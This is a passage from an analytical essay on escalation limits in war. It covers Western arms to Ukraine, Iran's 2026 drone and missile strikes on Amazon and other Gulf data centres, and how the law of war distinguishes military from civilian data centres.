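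Washington also used Russia's border as a limit. RAND's *Upping the Ante on Western Weapons Could End the Stalemate in Ukraine* (2024) records that in January 2024 Washington still did not allow Ukraine to fire American weapons into Russia. In May it allowed this near Kharkiv, a Ukrainian city that Russian troops were attacking from just across the border. In August, Ukrainian troops, some in Western vehicles, invaded Russia's Kursk region. According to Euromaidan Press, reports appeared in September that Washington and London were about to approve long-range strikes, but the decision came only after the American election in November. American officials said it was partly a response to the arrival of thousands of North Korean soldiers to fight for Russia.

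This part of the record does not fit Schelling's theory well. The rule against firing any Western weapon into Russia was very clear, yet Western governments lifted it in stages without starting the general war that Putin had described. The last stage did bring the strongest Russian response in the table, the missile launched at Dnipro. Russia notified Washington about half an hour before the launch so that nobody would mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. The missile was a different kind of weapon from any Russia had fired before, but Russia kept to its old limit on where to fire.

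Putin warned at the start of the invasion that anyone who interfered would face consequences unlike any in their history. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, concludes that many of Russia's red lines were means of coercion, not real thresholds. The coercion partly worked. According to an analysis in Time, Putin adjusted his nuclear threats to control the flow of Western weapons, and Washington's "slow yes" gave Ukraine enough to keep fighting but not enough to win.

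### Troops

Western governments have kept more consistently to the limit on combat troops, though not perfectly. An American document leaked in 2023 listed 97 special forces personnel from NATO countries in Ukraine, 50 of them British. Russian officials often say that NATO is already fighting Russia, yet Russia did not act on the leak. The United States likewise tolerated Soviet pilots secretly fighting its aircraft in the Korean War.

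Russia reacted more sharply to open talk of sending troops. In February 2024 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, refused to rule out sending troops to Ukraine, and within days Putin responded with a warning about nuclear war. In May Russia announced exercises with its shorter-range nuclear weapons, citing both Macron's remarks and a British minister's comment that Ukraine could use British weapons against targets in Russia.

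### Two explanations for Russia's restraint

The political scientist Dan Altman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that NATO was worrying about the wrong distinctions. He thought it would be reckless to fire openly on Russian forces or send organised combat units into Ukraine, but that supplying nearly any type of conventional weapon carried an acceptable risk. His reasoning resembles Schelling's argument about the commander at the river. If Russia did not retaliate the first time NATO shot down one of its aircraft, it could not credibly threaten to retaliate for the second or the tenth. There was no similar threshold between one type of weapon and another. The United States refused to help Poland transfer MiG-29 fighters to Ukraine, for example, but sent artillery that added more to Ukraine's fighting power.

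Altman even thought that NATO soldiers could resign and volunteer for Ukraine's army. He cited Elizabeth Grasmeder's data on more than 230 cases in which states recruited foreign soldiers. The recruiting state's enemy did not go to war with the soldiers' home country in any of them.

Later events mostly support his view on weapons. Poland and Slovakia sent MiG-29s in the spring of 2023, and Russia said only that it would destroy them. By mid-2024 the United States had supplied artillery, tanks and longer-range missiles without significant Russian retaliation. The Quincy Institute's *The Coming Russian Escalation With the West* (2024) acknowledged this but warned that it might not last.

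Carson, by contrast, attributes Russia's restraint to the West moving slowly, which gave each side time to learn what the other would tolerate. The United States spent weeks debating whether to send its Abrams tanks, and let British and German tanks arrive first. Stein (2023), in *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, likewise describes American policy as "learning by doing". *Averting Acute Escalation in Russia's War Against Ukraine*, a study from Oxford, describes "salami-slicing", in which governments divided military aid into small upgrades to reduce the risk of a severe response. Carson accepts that the delays hurt Ukraine on the battlefield.

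A simpler explanation is that Russia spared the hubs because it feared NATO. *Escalation in the War in Ukraine* (Frederick, Cozad and Stark, 2023) gives three reasons for Russian restraint and puts NATO's military capabilities and likely reactions first. The others are concern about reactions elsewhere, particularly in China, and a belief that Russia could reach its goals without escalating further.

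Russia has bombed Yavoriv but not Rzeszów, which could mean that it recognises the border as a stopping place or that it does not want to fight 32 countries. These explanations are hard to separate because NATO's guarantee begins at the border, and the guarantee may also help make the border stand out.

A neighbour of Ukraine outside NATO would provide a better test. If borders alone restrain Russia, an arms hub in Moldova should be about as safe as one in Romania. If NATO's strength restrains Russia, the Moldovan hub should be in much more danger. Russia has not openly attacked Moldova, but it has had little reason to, because Moldova is not a major route for weapons.

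A change in NATO's strength while the border stays the same would also help show which explanation is better, and something like this may be happening. YAC News' *Trump leaves Poland to confront Russian threats* (2026) reports that the United States has cut its troops in Europe and left the interception of Russian missiles to Poland. The chief of Poland's general staff has warned the allies that their air defences are inadequate. If Russia openly struck a hub after American support weakened, with no other major change in the war, fear of NATO would look like the better explanation. The incursions of 2026 are only weak evidence for this explanation, because Russia was also attacking western Ukraine more heavily.

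A large, sudden step by NATO would test whether gradual steps mattered. The closest case came in October 2023, when Ukraine fired its first ATACMS before anyone had announced their delivery. Russia did nothing unusual in response, but governments had discussed the missile publicly for more than a year, so Moscow had time to get used to the idea. A small, open deployment of combat troops would be more informative. Altman's theory predicts that Russia would respond more strongly to a few hundred soldiers than to several hundred more missiles, even if the missiles did it more harm. Russian records of what Putin and his generals feared would be better evidence still, but historians may wait decades for them.

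On present evidence, Altman is probably right that Western governments were more cautious than necessary about which types of weapon they supplied, at least in the first two years. It counts in his favour that he made his prediction early. But nobody knows what would have happened if those governments had moved faster, and Russia's reaction in November 2024 suggests that even incremental steps carried some risk.

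### From a supply hub to a data centre abroad

A data centre in a country that is not openly fighting can serve a belligerent, much as the airport at Rzeszów serves Ukraine. Microsoft reported in June 2022 that Russia had hit a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile early in the invasion, and that Ukraine had moved government data and services to commercial data centres elsewhere in Europe. Russia has not openly bombed any of the centres abroad. It may have had little to gain, since operators usually keep copies of important data in several buildings.

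Arms shipments are only partly comparable to computing supplied from abroad. Russia can spare the supply hub at Rzeszów, in Poland, and still destroy a shipment after it enters Ukraine. Computing arrives by cable or satellite, so an attacker has no convoy to hit in the receiving country and has more reason to strike the data centre.

The line between supply and participation is also harder to see for data centres. Putin said in March 2024 that airfields in third countries would become legitimate targets if Ukrainian F-16s flew missions from them. He was distinguishing airfields that aircraft pass through from those they fight from. A data centre that stores an army's payroll resembles a warehouse, while one that helps select targets during a battle is closer to an airfield used for combat missions. The two data centres look identical from outside, and one building can do both jobs on the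 same day.

Most of the hubs and data centres that Russia has spared are in countries that NATO protects. Iran's strikes in the Gulf showed that being in a third country does not protect such buildings everywhere.

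## Iran's strikes on commercial data centres in the Gulf in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran fired back at Israel, at American bases and at the Gulf states that host them. On 1 March its drones hit buildings belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The Intercept (2026) described this as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. Russia had hit a Ukrainian government data centre in 2022, so the attack was a first only for private data centres.

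### The first strikes

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power supply and far enough from the other zones that a single fire or flood should not stop them all. The region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has three zones, and on 1 March customers in two of them began to report outages. Amazon first said that "objects" had struck one building at about 4:30 am Pacific time and started a fire, as quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

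About 36 hours later Amazon said more plainly that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE and that a drone strike "in close proximity" had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, blames debris for the Bahrain damage. An attack on something else may therefore have damaged the Bahrain site.

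Tom's Hardware reported that the strikes took two of the three UAE zones offline. TechRepublic's *AWS Data Centers Hit* (2026) counted dozens of disrupted or degraded cloud services. People in the region had trouble with banking and payments. Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

Separate zones protect much better against accidents than against an enemy. If each of three zones has an independent 1% chance per year of a failure lasting weeks, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 1 in 3,400. But failures caused by an enemy are not independent, because an attacker that has hit one zone has shown that it has the means and motive to hit the next.

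The third zone stayed online. Iran may have spared it, missed it or not known where it was, and no one could tell which from the damage.

Iran had not announced a limit beforehand, and its later explanations are hard to reconcile. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which controls most of Iran's missiles, said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. According to RUSI, the IRGC also told state media that it wanted to find out what part such sites play in enemy military and intelligence work, which implies that it did not already know.

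RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target. But it thinks Iran almost certainly did not know whether American or Israeli forces used these buildings. AWS hosts the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the American military, so the accusation against Amazon has some basis. However, nobody has publicly shown that military work of this kind ran at the damaged sites.

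RUSI suggests other possible motives, including frightening investors away from the Gulf, using up the region's air defences and making ordinary residents feel the effects of the war. RUSI also leaves open the possibility that a junior commander chose the targets, in which case there may have been no deliberate limit for Washington to recognise.

Outsiders interpreted the strikes in two main ways. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that analysts saw a new kind of war in which AI has a strategic role. An expert quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) thought Iran was signalling that direct conflict with it would bring heavy losses. The second interpretation fits better, because the first implies that Iran would have concentrated on computing, and it also fired at refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions,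 as Goldman (2026) recounts in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*.

### A bank, a branch or a data centre

Early on 11 March a missile hit a building on Haghani Street in Tehran belonging to Bank Sepah, a large state-owned bank. The Jerusalem Post identified the building as the bank's data centre and noted that Bank Sepah pays most of the salaries of Iran's armed forces. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) reported that the missile destroyed the building while the bank was processing military pay. A Reuters report, which ARY News published as *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026), called it an administrative building. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said it was a branch "full of employees".

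Bank Sepah's online services had already failed the day before the missile strike, in what The Jerusalem Post called an apparent cyber attack. Iranian media blamed a "system switch". IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) points out that damage to one building would not normally stop a whole banking network, so the outage is a poor measure of the missile's effect. Geopolitical Monitor nevertheless credits the strike with crippling the bank, and sees it as part of a campaign against Iran's financial system that was moving from sanctions and cyber operations to bombing. If the outage was a cyber attack and this reading is correct, the attackers moved from cyber to conventional attack on the same bank within about a day.

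According to Georgia Tech, American or Israeli forces apparently fired the missile. Iran thus had little information beyond the building itself, which it chose to treat as a bank. A spokesman for the Khatam al-Anbiya headquarters, Iran's central military command, called the attack an "illegitimate and uncommon action". He said it was forcing Iran to target economic centres and banks in the region linked to the United States and Israel. Two days later a drone hit Dubai's international financial centre, where Goldman Sachs has offices, and caused minor damage to one building, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

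In its statement, Iran used a threshold as Schelling described, arguing that the enemy had done something different in kind and so the old limit no longer applied. But Iran had bombed Amazon data centres ten days earlier, so it can hardly have been observing a limit on economic targets in general. A narrower limit on banks is more plausible, since a drone hit a Dubai district full of them soon after the threat.

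The United States may have seen the sequence differently. Goldman writes that Iran bombarded its neighbours' data centres and the United States "responded by attacking one of Iran's". This is his description, not an official's. If it is accurate, the United States thought it was responding in kind, while Iran saw the war's first attack on a bank. As with India and Pakistan in 2025, each side could believe that the other had escalated.

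On 11 March, an Iranian news agency listed technology companies as possible "future targets", according to Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets*. RUSI names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia among the companies on a list from the Tasnim agency, and Goldman puts the number of regional sites at 29. The list made American technology companies a declared class of target, so the earlier strikes on Amazon could no longer be taken for an isolated event.

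### Batelco, Oracle and Sharif University

Amazon reported a second disruption in Bahrain on 23 March. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* quotes the company advising customers to keep moving their work to other regions.

On 1 April, a day after publicly threatening a dozen or more American companies, Iran struck the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's state-run telecommunications company, at Hamala. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026) says that fires there were confirmed and that the site hosts AWS equipment. Georgia Tech cites a *Financial Times* report that an Iranian drone hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain that day, which is probably the same attack. The IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's cloud centre, but the public evidence confirms only the fires.

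This time the IRGC gave a new reason, accusing the companies of espionage that helped the United States and Israel assassinate Iranians. According to The Express Tribune's *IRGC says 'attacked, destroyed' Amazon cloud computing centre in Bahrain* (2026), the IRGC called the strike a "first practical warning" and threatened the "complete destruction of these companies in the region" if the assassinations continued. This was a fairly clear red line, since the United States and Israel knew what they would have to stop doing.

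The targets were less clear than the demand. China Daily (2026) reports that in the same statement the IRGC claimed attacks on two steel companies in Abu Dhabi and an aluminium plant in Bahrain. These have no obvious part in locating Iranian officials, so an American reader could reasonably doubt that espionage was what put a company at risk. The IRGC also described the Bahrain strike as its first action against such firms, which leaves out the strikes of 1 March.

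On 2 April Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai. The UAE government rejected the claim, according to a headline in Ground News' *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai*, and no independent assessment of damage was available at the time. Both governments had reasons to distort the truth, since Iran wanted to show that it carried out its threats and the UAE wanted to reassure investors. A denial like this can reduce tension, as Iran's own denial may have done after the American cyber attack of 2019, but it also leaves the other side unsure whether Iran has extended its attacks from one company to another.

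Four days later, an air strike hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. In an open letter, the university's president (2026) attributed the strike to the United States and Israel and wrote that it had destroyed servers and research data accumulated over decades. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) adds that the centre supported Iran's artificial intelligence platform.

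Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside Iranian universities. The university's president described the computing centre as civilian. In Bahrain, Iran called its target an instrument of espionage. By early April both sides had hit data centres, and each claimed its targets were military. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the IRGC.

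### The July attacks in Bahrain

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but it collapsed and full-scale fighting resumed in July. On 21 July the IRGC claimed that it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) reports that the IRGC said it was responding to an American attack the day before on "civilian facilities in Darkhovin", where Iran is building a nuclear power plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency was still reviewing reports of the Darkhovin attack.

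Iran International's *IRGC says it struck Amazon data center in Bahrain again* (2026) reports that the IRGC said on 24 July it had hit the site again and destroyed the remaining building. Bahrain and Amazon did not confirm this claim or the earlier one. W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on AWS's status page after the first claim.

The best evidence comes from the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 24, 2026* (2026). In satellite images from 22 July, an open-source analyst found damage at a Batelco data centre in Askar, a separate site from the headquarters that Iran hit in April. The analyst reported that Batelco hosts AWS servers in Bahrain, but the institute could not confirm that the Askar building held any or that the American military used it. Iran therefore very probably damaged a data centre,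 but it is less certain whose computers were inside.

### What Amazon could not restore

On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, Amazon concluded that it could not recover anything customers had kept only in one of the three UAE zones, the one that "objects" had hit on 1 March, according to Haranas. In Bahrain, where the attacks had damaged several zones, the whole region was effectively offline. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that customers had to move their work elsewhere.

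In *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, Markovic (2026) calls the loss of data permanent. It affected customers who had kept their only copy at the affected facilities. Amazon said most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach. Public reports give the number of zones affected but not the amount of data lost or the number of customers who lost it, so the size of the loss is hard to judge.

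Amazon promised to replace the damaged infrastructure and give an update "in the coming months". Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the company gave no timetable and that the UAE was considering underground data centres. By early December, nine months after the first strikes, Amazon appears not to have announced a date for restoring full service. JINSA's *Iran War Update 7.27.26* (2026) reported that American strikes on Iran had stopped by 26 July and quoted the American ambassador to the United Nations as saying that the halt would give diplomacy "some space".

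If Iran wanted to make the Gulf look unsafe for investors, it had some success. Goldman reports that insurance costs for data centres were rising sharply, and cites a broker who said some clients were reconsidering whether to build.

### Reprisal or pretext

Iran presented most of these attacks as answers to something, but the reason kept changing.

| Date | Target | Reason Iran gave | Evidence of damage |
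|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | AWS sites in the UAE and Bahrain | Amazon's support for the American military | Amazon confirmed two direct hits in the UAE and damage from a nearby strike in Bahrain |
| 1 April | Batelco headquarters at Hamala, Bahrain | Assassinations of Iranians | Confirmed fires |
| 2 April | Oracle data centre in Dubai | The same campaign against "espionage" companies | None; the UAE government denied the attack |
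| 21 July | "Amazon" data centre in Bahrain, probably Batelco's at Askar | The American attack on Darkhovin | Satellite images |
| 24 July | Remaining building at the same site | Its role in supplying intelligence to the American military | Iran's claim only |

An attacker that matches in kind tries to hit the same type of target its enemy hit. Iran did this at least once in July. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 18, 2026* (2026) records an alleged American strike on an Iranian desalination plant on 17 July and an Iranian strike on a Kuwaiti power and desalination plant the next day. Anyone could see without being told that these targets matched. A data centre is a much weaker match for a nuclear power plant under construction, because the two share only a broad category such as "civilian infrastructure", which would also include a hospital or a bridge.

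The order of events is weaker evidence of a genuine reprisal than it seems. Suppose the United States hit something Iran could call civilian on one night in three. Even if Iran had chosen its target weeks before, the chance of a suitable provocation in the previous two nights would be 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. If Iran was really replying, a provocation was certain to come first. By Bayes' rule, the sequence multiplies the odds of a genuine reprisal by 1 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.8, which would raise an observer's estimate from 20% to about 31%.

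For the desalination plants, by contrast, if a planned attack would have hit the same rare type of target only one time in 20, the same observer should raise their estimate from 20% to 83%. These inputs are guesses, but they show why an enemy can infer more from the type of target than from the timing of the attack.

The IRGC also undermined its explanation that the strike was a response to an attack on Darkhovin. Goldman reports that, in a Telegram post after the attack of 21 July, the Iranian side said it had struck the data centre because Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. By 24 July that was the main reason given. L'Orient Today's *Iran military says attacked US bases in Jordan, Kuwait* (2026) quotes the IRGC calling the site an "intelligence data center", and Darkhovin was no longer the stated cause. If the data centre was a military target, Iran did not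 need an attack on Darkhovin to justify striking it, and the strike was not a like-for-like response to harm to civilian infrastructure.

The Institute for the Study of War dates Iran's first claim about the Askar site to 18 July, two days before the attack on Darkhovin, which would mean that Darkhovin was not the original reason. However, the institute may have the wrong day, because other reports give 21 July and the IRGC counted its attack of 24 July as the second.

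The institute believes that Iran attacked for its own purposes and framed the attacks as retaliation. One purpose was probably to punish Bahrain for hosting American forces and push its government to ask Washington to stop. This seems the best explanation for the July strikes, although Iran may also have wanted to show that it would respond in some way to the attack on Darkhovin. A nuclear power plant would have been a closer match for Darkhovin, and the only one in the Gulf's Arab states is Barakah in the UAE. Attacking it would have been far more dangerous, so Iran could have deliberately chosen a data centre as a milder substitute. But Iran did not say so, and nobody could have inferred it from the damage.

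The strike on Bank Sepah probably made Iran more willing to attack banks, but it was at most an excuse to continue attacking data centres.

The United States did not have a policy of matching attacks either. In July President Trump threatened to destroy an Iranian bridge or power plant for every attack on shipping. Araghchi replied that Iran would follow the principle of "an eye for an eye", and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, described Trump's policy as "a head for an eye". Both governments were describing how much they would retaliate for each attack, which is a matter of degree, and they did not agree on the amount.

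### American companies on Gulf territory

Amazon's sites were American property in countries that had not attacked Iran when the first drones arrived. An ally's promise to defend a country deters attacks on it best while the ally is still at peace. Russia has openly spared the supply hub at Rzeszów, partly because an attack on Poland could bring NATO into the war. The Gulf states also had American protection, but the United States was already bombing Iran, so striking a building in Dubai could make the war worse but could not bring the United States into it.

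The host countries also took part in the war. The Institute for the Study of War says that the UAE struck a refinery on Iran's Lavan Island in April. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Bahrain and Kuwait secretly struck sites inside Iran some time after 11 July, with intelligence and air cover from the UAE. Iran's foreign ministry demanded that the Gulf states and Jordan formally deny having helped the American campaign, and claimed a right to hit American bases and assets on their soil if they had helped. These attacks on Iran came too late to explain its strikes of 1 March, but they may help to explain those in July. If Iran knew of the secret raids, it may have hit Bahrain's state-run telecommunications company to punish Bahrain, despite what the IRGC said about Darkhovin.

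In April the IRGC threatened to destroy companies "in the region", but it did not threaten their far larger facilities in the United States. American leaders could have taken this as a limit at the US border, the sort of line Schelling thought most recognisable.

Observers can learn little from Iran's decision to spare American soil, though, if Iran could not have attacked it. No Iranian missile can reach the United States. Suppose an Iran with no wish to hold back would still have left data centres in the United States physically untouched with probability 0.95. The restraint then multiplies the odds that Iran had limited aims by only 1.05, which raises an observer's estimate of that probability from 20% to 21%.

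A country can attack distant targets without missiles. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them against bombers at air bases. Experts told Axios that data centres in the United States could be vulnerable to physical or cyber attack, and nearly 3,000 more were planned or under construction there in late 2025. Iranian hackers had attacked American banks more than a decade earlier. If Iran had a realistic way to attack from inside the United States and chose not to use it, the 0.95 might fall to 0.7, and the observer should move to about 26%. The public does not know whether Iran had such plans, though American intelligence agencies may.

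Iran's aim of putting pressure on the Gulf states also helps explain why its strikes stayed in the region. Destroying a data centre in Virginia would have done nothing to make Bahrain ask American forces to leave. The phrase "in the region" may therefore describe where Iran had both weapons and leverage, and not be an attempt to reassure Washington. Iran's lack of reach and its aim in the Gulf are enough to explain the limit, and there is hardly any evidence of deliberate restraint.

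A limit that a country keeps to at first only because it cannot cross it can still serve as a stopping point. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* argues that large countries such as the United States and China keep most of their data centres at home, where borders protect them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Borders protect them partly because of distance and partly because of what an attack on home territory would mean. Iran's borders did not protect its own data centres, because the United States and Israel were already bombing Tehran. Under a mutual rule against hitting data centres on home territory, Iran would have given up almost nothing, while its enemies would have given up targets they wanted.

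Nationality was a second limit on Iran's choice of companies, and those it named were American. RUSI notes that Alibaba and other Chinese firms have a smaller but growing presence in the Gulf, and that an attack on any foreign company's data centre could have frightened investors in much the same way. Iran had a strong reason to leave out Chinese companies, since China is the only major buyer of its oil.

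A famous company's nationality is easy to recognise. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that to Iran, Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it". But two of the buildings that Iran attacked as Amazon's belonged to a Bahraini state company that reportedly housed Amazon's servers. If a tenant's nationality can make a building a target, the limit on targets depends on rental contracts that few outsiders have seen. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or of where each customer's work runs, and they can move that work between countries.

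### Attacks in Russia and Ukraine

*Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, October 2026) lists Russia and Ukraine alongside the Gulf as places where data centres have been attacked. The German broadcaster DW also reports that attackers have singled out IT infrastructure in the war in Ukraine. Like the strikes on Tehran, those attacks hit countries that were at war, not third countries.

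An earlier attack in the war between Russia and Ukraine matched its provocation more closely than anything Iran did to Amazon. War on the Rocks reports that in April 2024, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service broke into OwenCloud, a Russian data centre whose customers included energy and aerospace companies and the military. They destroyed 300 terabytes of data in response to Russian attacks on Ukraine's digital infrastructure. The hackers aimed to erase data, which did not require damaging the building. Iran's drones wrecked buildings, but most of Amazon's customers could carry on from copies elsewhere.

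## How the law of war separates military from civilian data centres

Iran said it bombed Amazon's buildings because they served the American military. This was also a legal claim, because the law of war lets armed forces attack military objectives but requires them to spare civilian objects. If two enemies could both tell military data centres from civilian ones, they would have a limit on targets that officers on both sides had already studied.

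### The two conditions

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, distinguishes military objectives from civilian objects. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian.

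Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the Protocol, but customary law binds them to much the same rule. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regards the Protocol's definition as customary. The American military's *Law of War Manual* uses the same definition.

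A data centre on an industrial estate is usually not military by nature, as a tank is, or by location, as a building inside a base may be. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, published soon after the strikes of March 2026, therefore concentrates on use (what the building does now) and purpose (what the enemy will do with it later). A data centre contributes to military action if it stores military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs AI for the armed forces, but not if it holds only the personnel files of park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers.

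Because this threshold is fairly low, much depends on the second condition. Past use is not enough to meet it. If an army trained a language model in one data centre and now runs it in another, bombing the first gives the attacker no definite military advantage.

Lawyers disagree about how to prove purpose. According to Just Security, the use of the building matters, not any contract between its owner and the armed forces. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two professors at the US Military Academy, accepts a contract for military use of the equipment as sufficient evidence of the enemy's intent. It adds that unusually powerful computers may qualify as military objectives because of what they can do, even before any soldier has used them. This could include much of the hardware behind advanced AI, although the professors warn against presuming so and still require an attack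 to offer a definite military advantage.

The prevailing view is that a commander who is in doubt must treat the object as civilian. The American manual has included this rule since 2023. Nobody has fixed a percentage for how sure he must be. According to an analysis in Just Security, the required certainty depends on the value of the target, the degree of uncertainty and the harm to civilians if he is wrong. He must also settle the question before he attacks, so under this analysis he may not bomb a data centre to find out what it does. Iran gave this as one of its reasons for attacking.

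### Amazon's buildings under the test

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a contract to supply computing to the American military, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which RUSI values at $9 billion. The contract shows that Amazon works for American forces, but not where. Amazon has more than 900 data centres in over 50 countries, according to Moffet and Travers in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. If 50 of those data centres did American military work, and an attacker knew nothing else, the chance that a particular one was involved would be about 6%.

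An American rule makes it less likely that the Gulf sites stored US government data. Cloud contractors must keep that data inside the United States unless it is on Defense Department premises or the responsible official approves another location. Amazon's Gulf buildings were not on American bases, and Just Security knows of no approval to store the data there.

AI that supports a fast-moving operation works better on nearby computers because distance adds delay. According to Just Security, if American forces used the Gulf sites at all, they more likely used them to run AI than to store data. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iranian state media claimed American forces used AI on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. American media have also reported that the military used Claude in operations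 against Iran.

However, *Clouds of war* (2026), by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, finds no public information that the buildings contributed to military operations. Experts draw different conclusions from this. Just Security declines to give a verdict. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thinks the infrastructure was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful, according to Desmarais's *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026). Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes.

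The presumption of civilian status favours the critics, unless Iran had unpublished intelligence. But an Iranian commander could have issued the same statement whether acting on excellent intelligence or guessing, so the United States could not have known which from the statement alone.

### Military and civilian customers in one building

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 servers and an army uses 20 of them. The lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept that under the "dominant legal view" the whole physical object can qualify as a military objective. The main dispute is over what the attacker owes the owners of the other 980 servers.

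The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel hold that when an attacker cannot hit one part of an object without damaging the rest, its civilian parts do not count separately. On this view, the attacker need not count damage to the 980 servers, but must still consider nearby homes and civilians in or around the building.

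The ICRC accepts that the building is a military objective but says the attacker must weigh the harm to its civilian parts and take feasible steps to reduce it. If a cyber operation could lock the army out of its 20 servers as effectively as a missile, the attacker should use the cyber operation. Moffet and Travers go further, arguing that bombing a shared data centre may be indiscriminate because explosives cannot be directed at particular servers. In the Gulf, fire and the water used to fight it added to the damage.

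The American and Israeli view is simpler for commanders to apply, and under it an enemy gains nothing by mixing its work with everyone else's. But hundreds of businesses can lose protection without knowing it because of a single military tenant. The ICRC's view protects those businesses better, but there is no common unit for comparing lost servers with military advantage, so two honest commanders could reach opposite answers. In Schelling's terms, the American and Israeli rule is closer to a difference in kind, while the ICRC's introduces a difference in degree.

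Even the ICRC's view may leave out much of what civilians lose. Inconvenience does not count, so the banking problems in Dubai would matter only if they led to physical harm such as severe hunger. Lawyers still dispute whether data is an "object", and if it is not, erasing a company's only records may not count either. The attacker also has to consider only the harm it can foresee, and cloud companies' secrecy about their customers hides which data centres serve hospitals as well as which serve armies.

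Lawyers also disagree about backups. Suppose an army keeps copies of the same intelligence files in five commercial data centres. According to Just Security, destroying one copy would still bring a definite, though small, advantage. UNIDIR says that attackers must judge the advantage without regard to backups. The Lieber Institute article suggests that the advantage might be too small to satisfy the test. Depending on which view is right, all five data centres are military objectives, or possibly none are.

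Owners of shared infrastructure are unlikely to be compensated. Abuwasel cites a case from the Spanish-American War, in which the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables in 1898. A tribunal rejected the company's claim in 1923, partly because the company's agreement with Spain required it to carry official messages.

### What an enemy can see from outside

In *Vilken server får jag bekämpa?*, Sävland (2026), a Swedish army captain, imagines a brigade that traces enemy activity to a digital service which gathers sensor data and helps direct fire. The service runs in a commercial cloud that can shift the computation from one server to another. The brigade has found the service, but it does not know whether its target is one server, several or the whole data centre.

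A cloud operator can move work within minutes, while planning an air strike usually takes longer. If there is a 10% chance each day that military work will leave a building, a week-old report that the work is there has only about a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of still being right. The building's legal status may have changed even though it looks the same.

A data centre's owner, like an attacker, may not know whether it is being used for military purposes. Israel's Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, reportedly used Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft had not established this itself, and cut off some of the unit's services in 2025 after journalists exposed the arrangement. An enemy would have had to find out from outside the company.

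An attacker can see some other things, but they are only loosely connected with the fact that the law cares about.

| Visible sign | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The fence of a military base | The armed forces control the site | Says nothing about military work in commercial buildings |
| Government ownership | The state uses the site | It may hold only tax or health records, or rent space to private firms |
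| A published contract | The company works for the armed forces | Rarely identifies a building, and the work can move |
| Power use and cooling equipment | The size of the site, and perhaps the presence of AI chips | Does not identify the customer |

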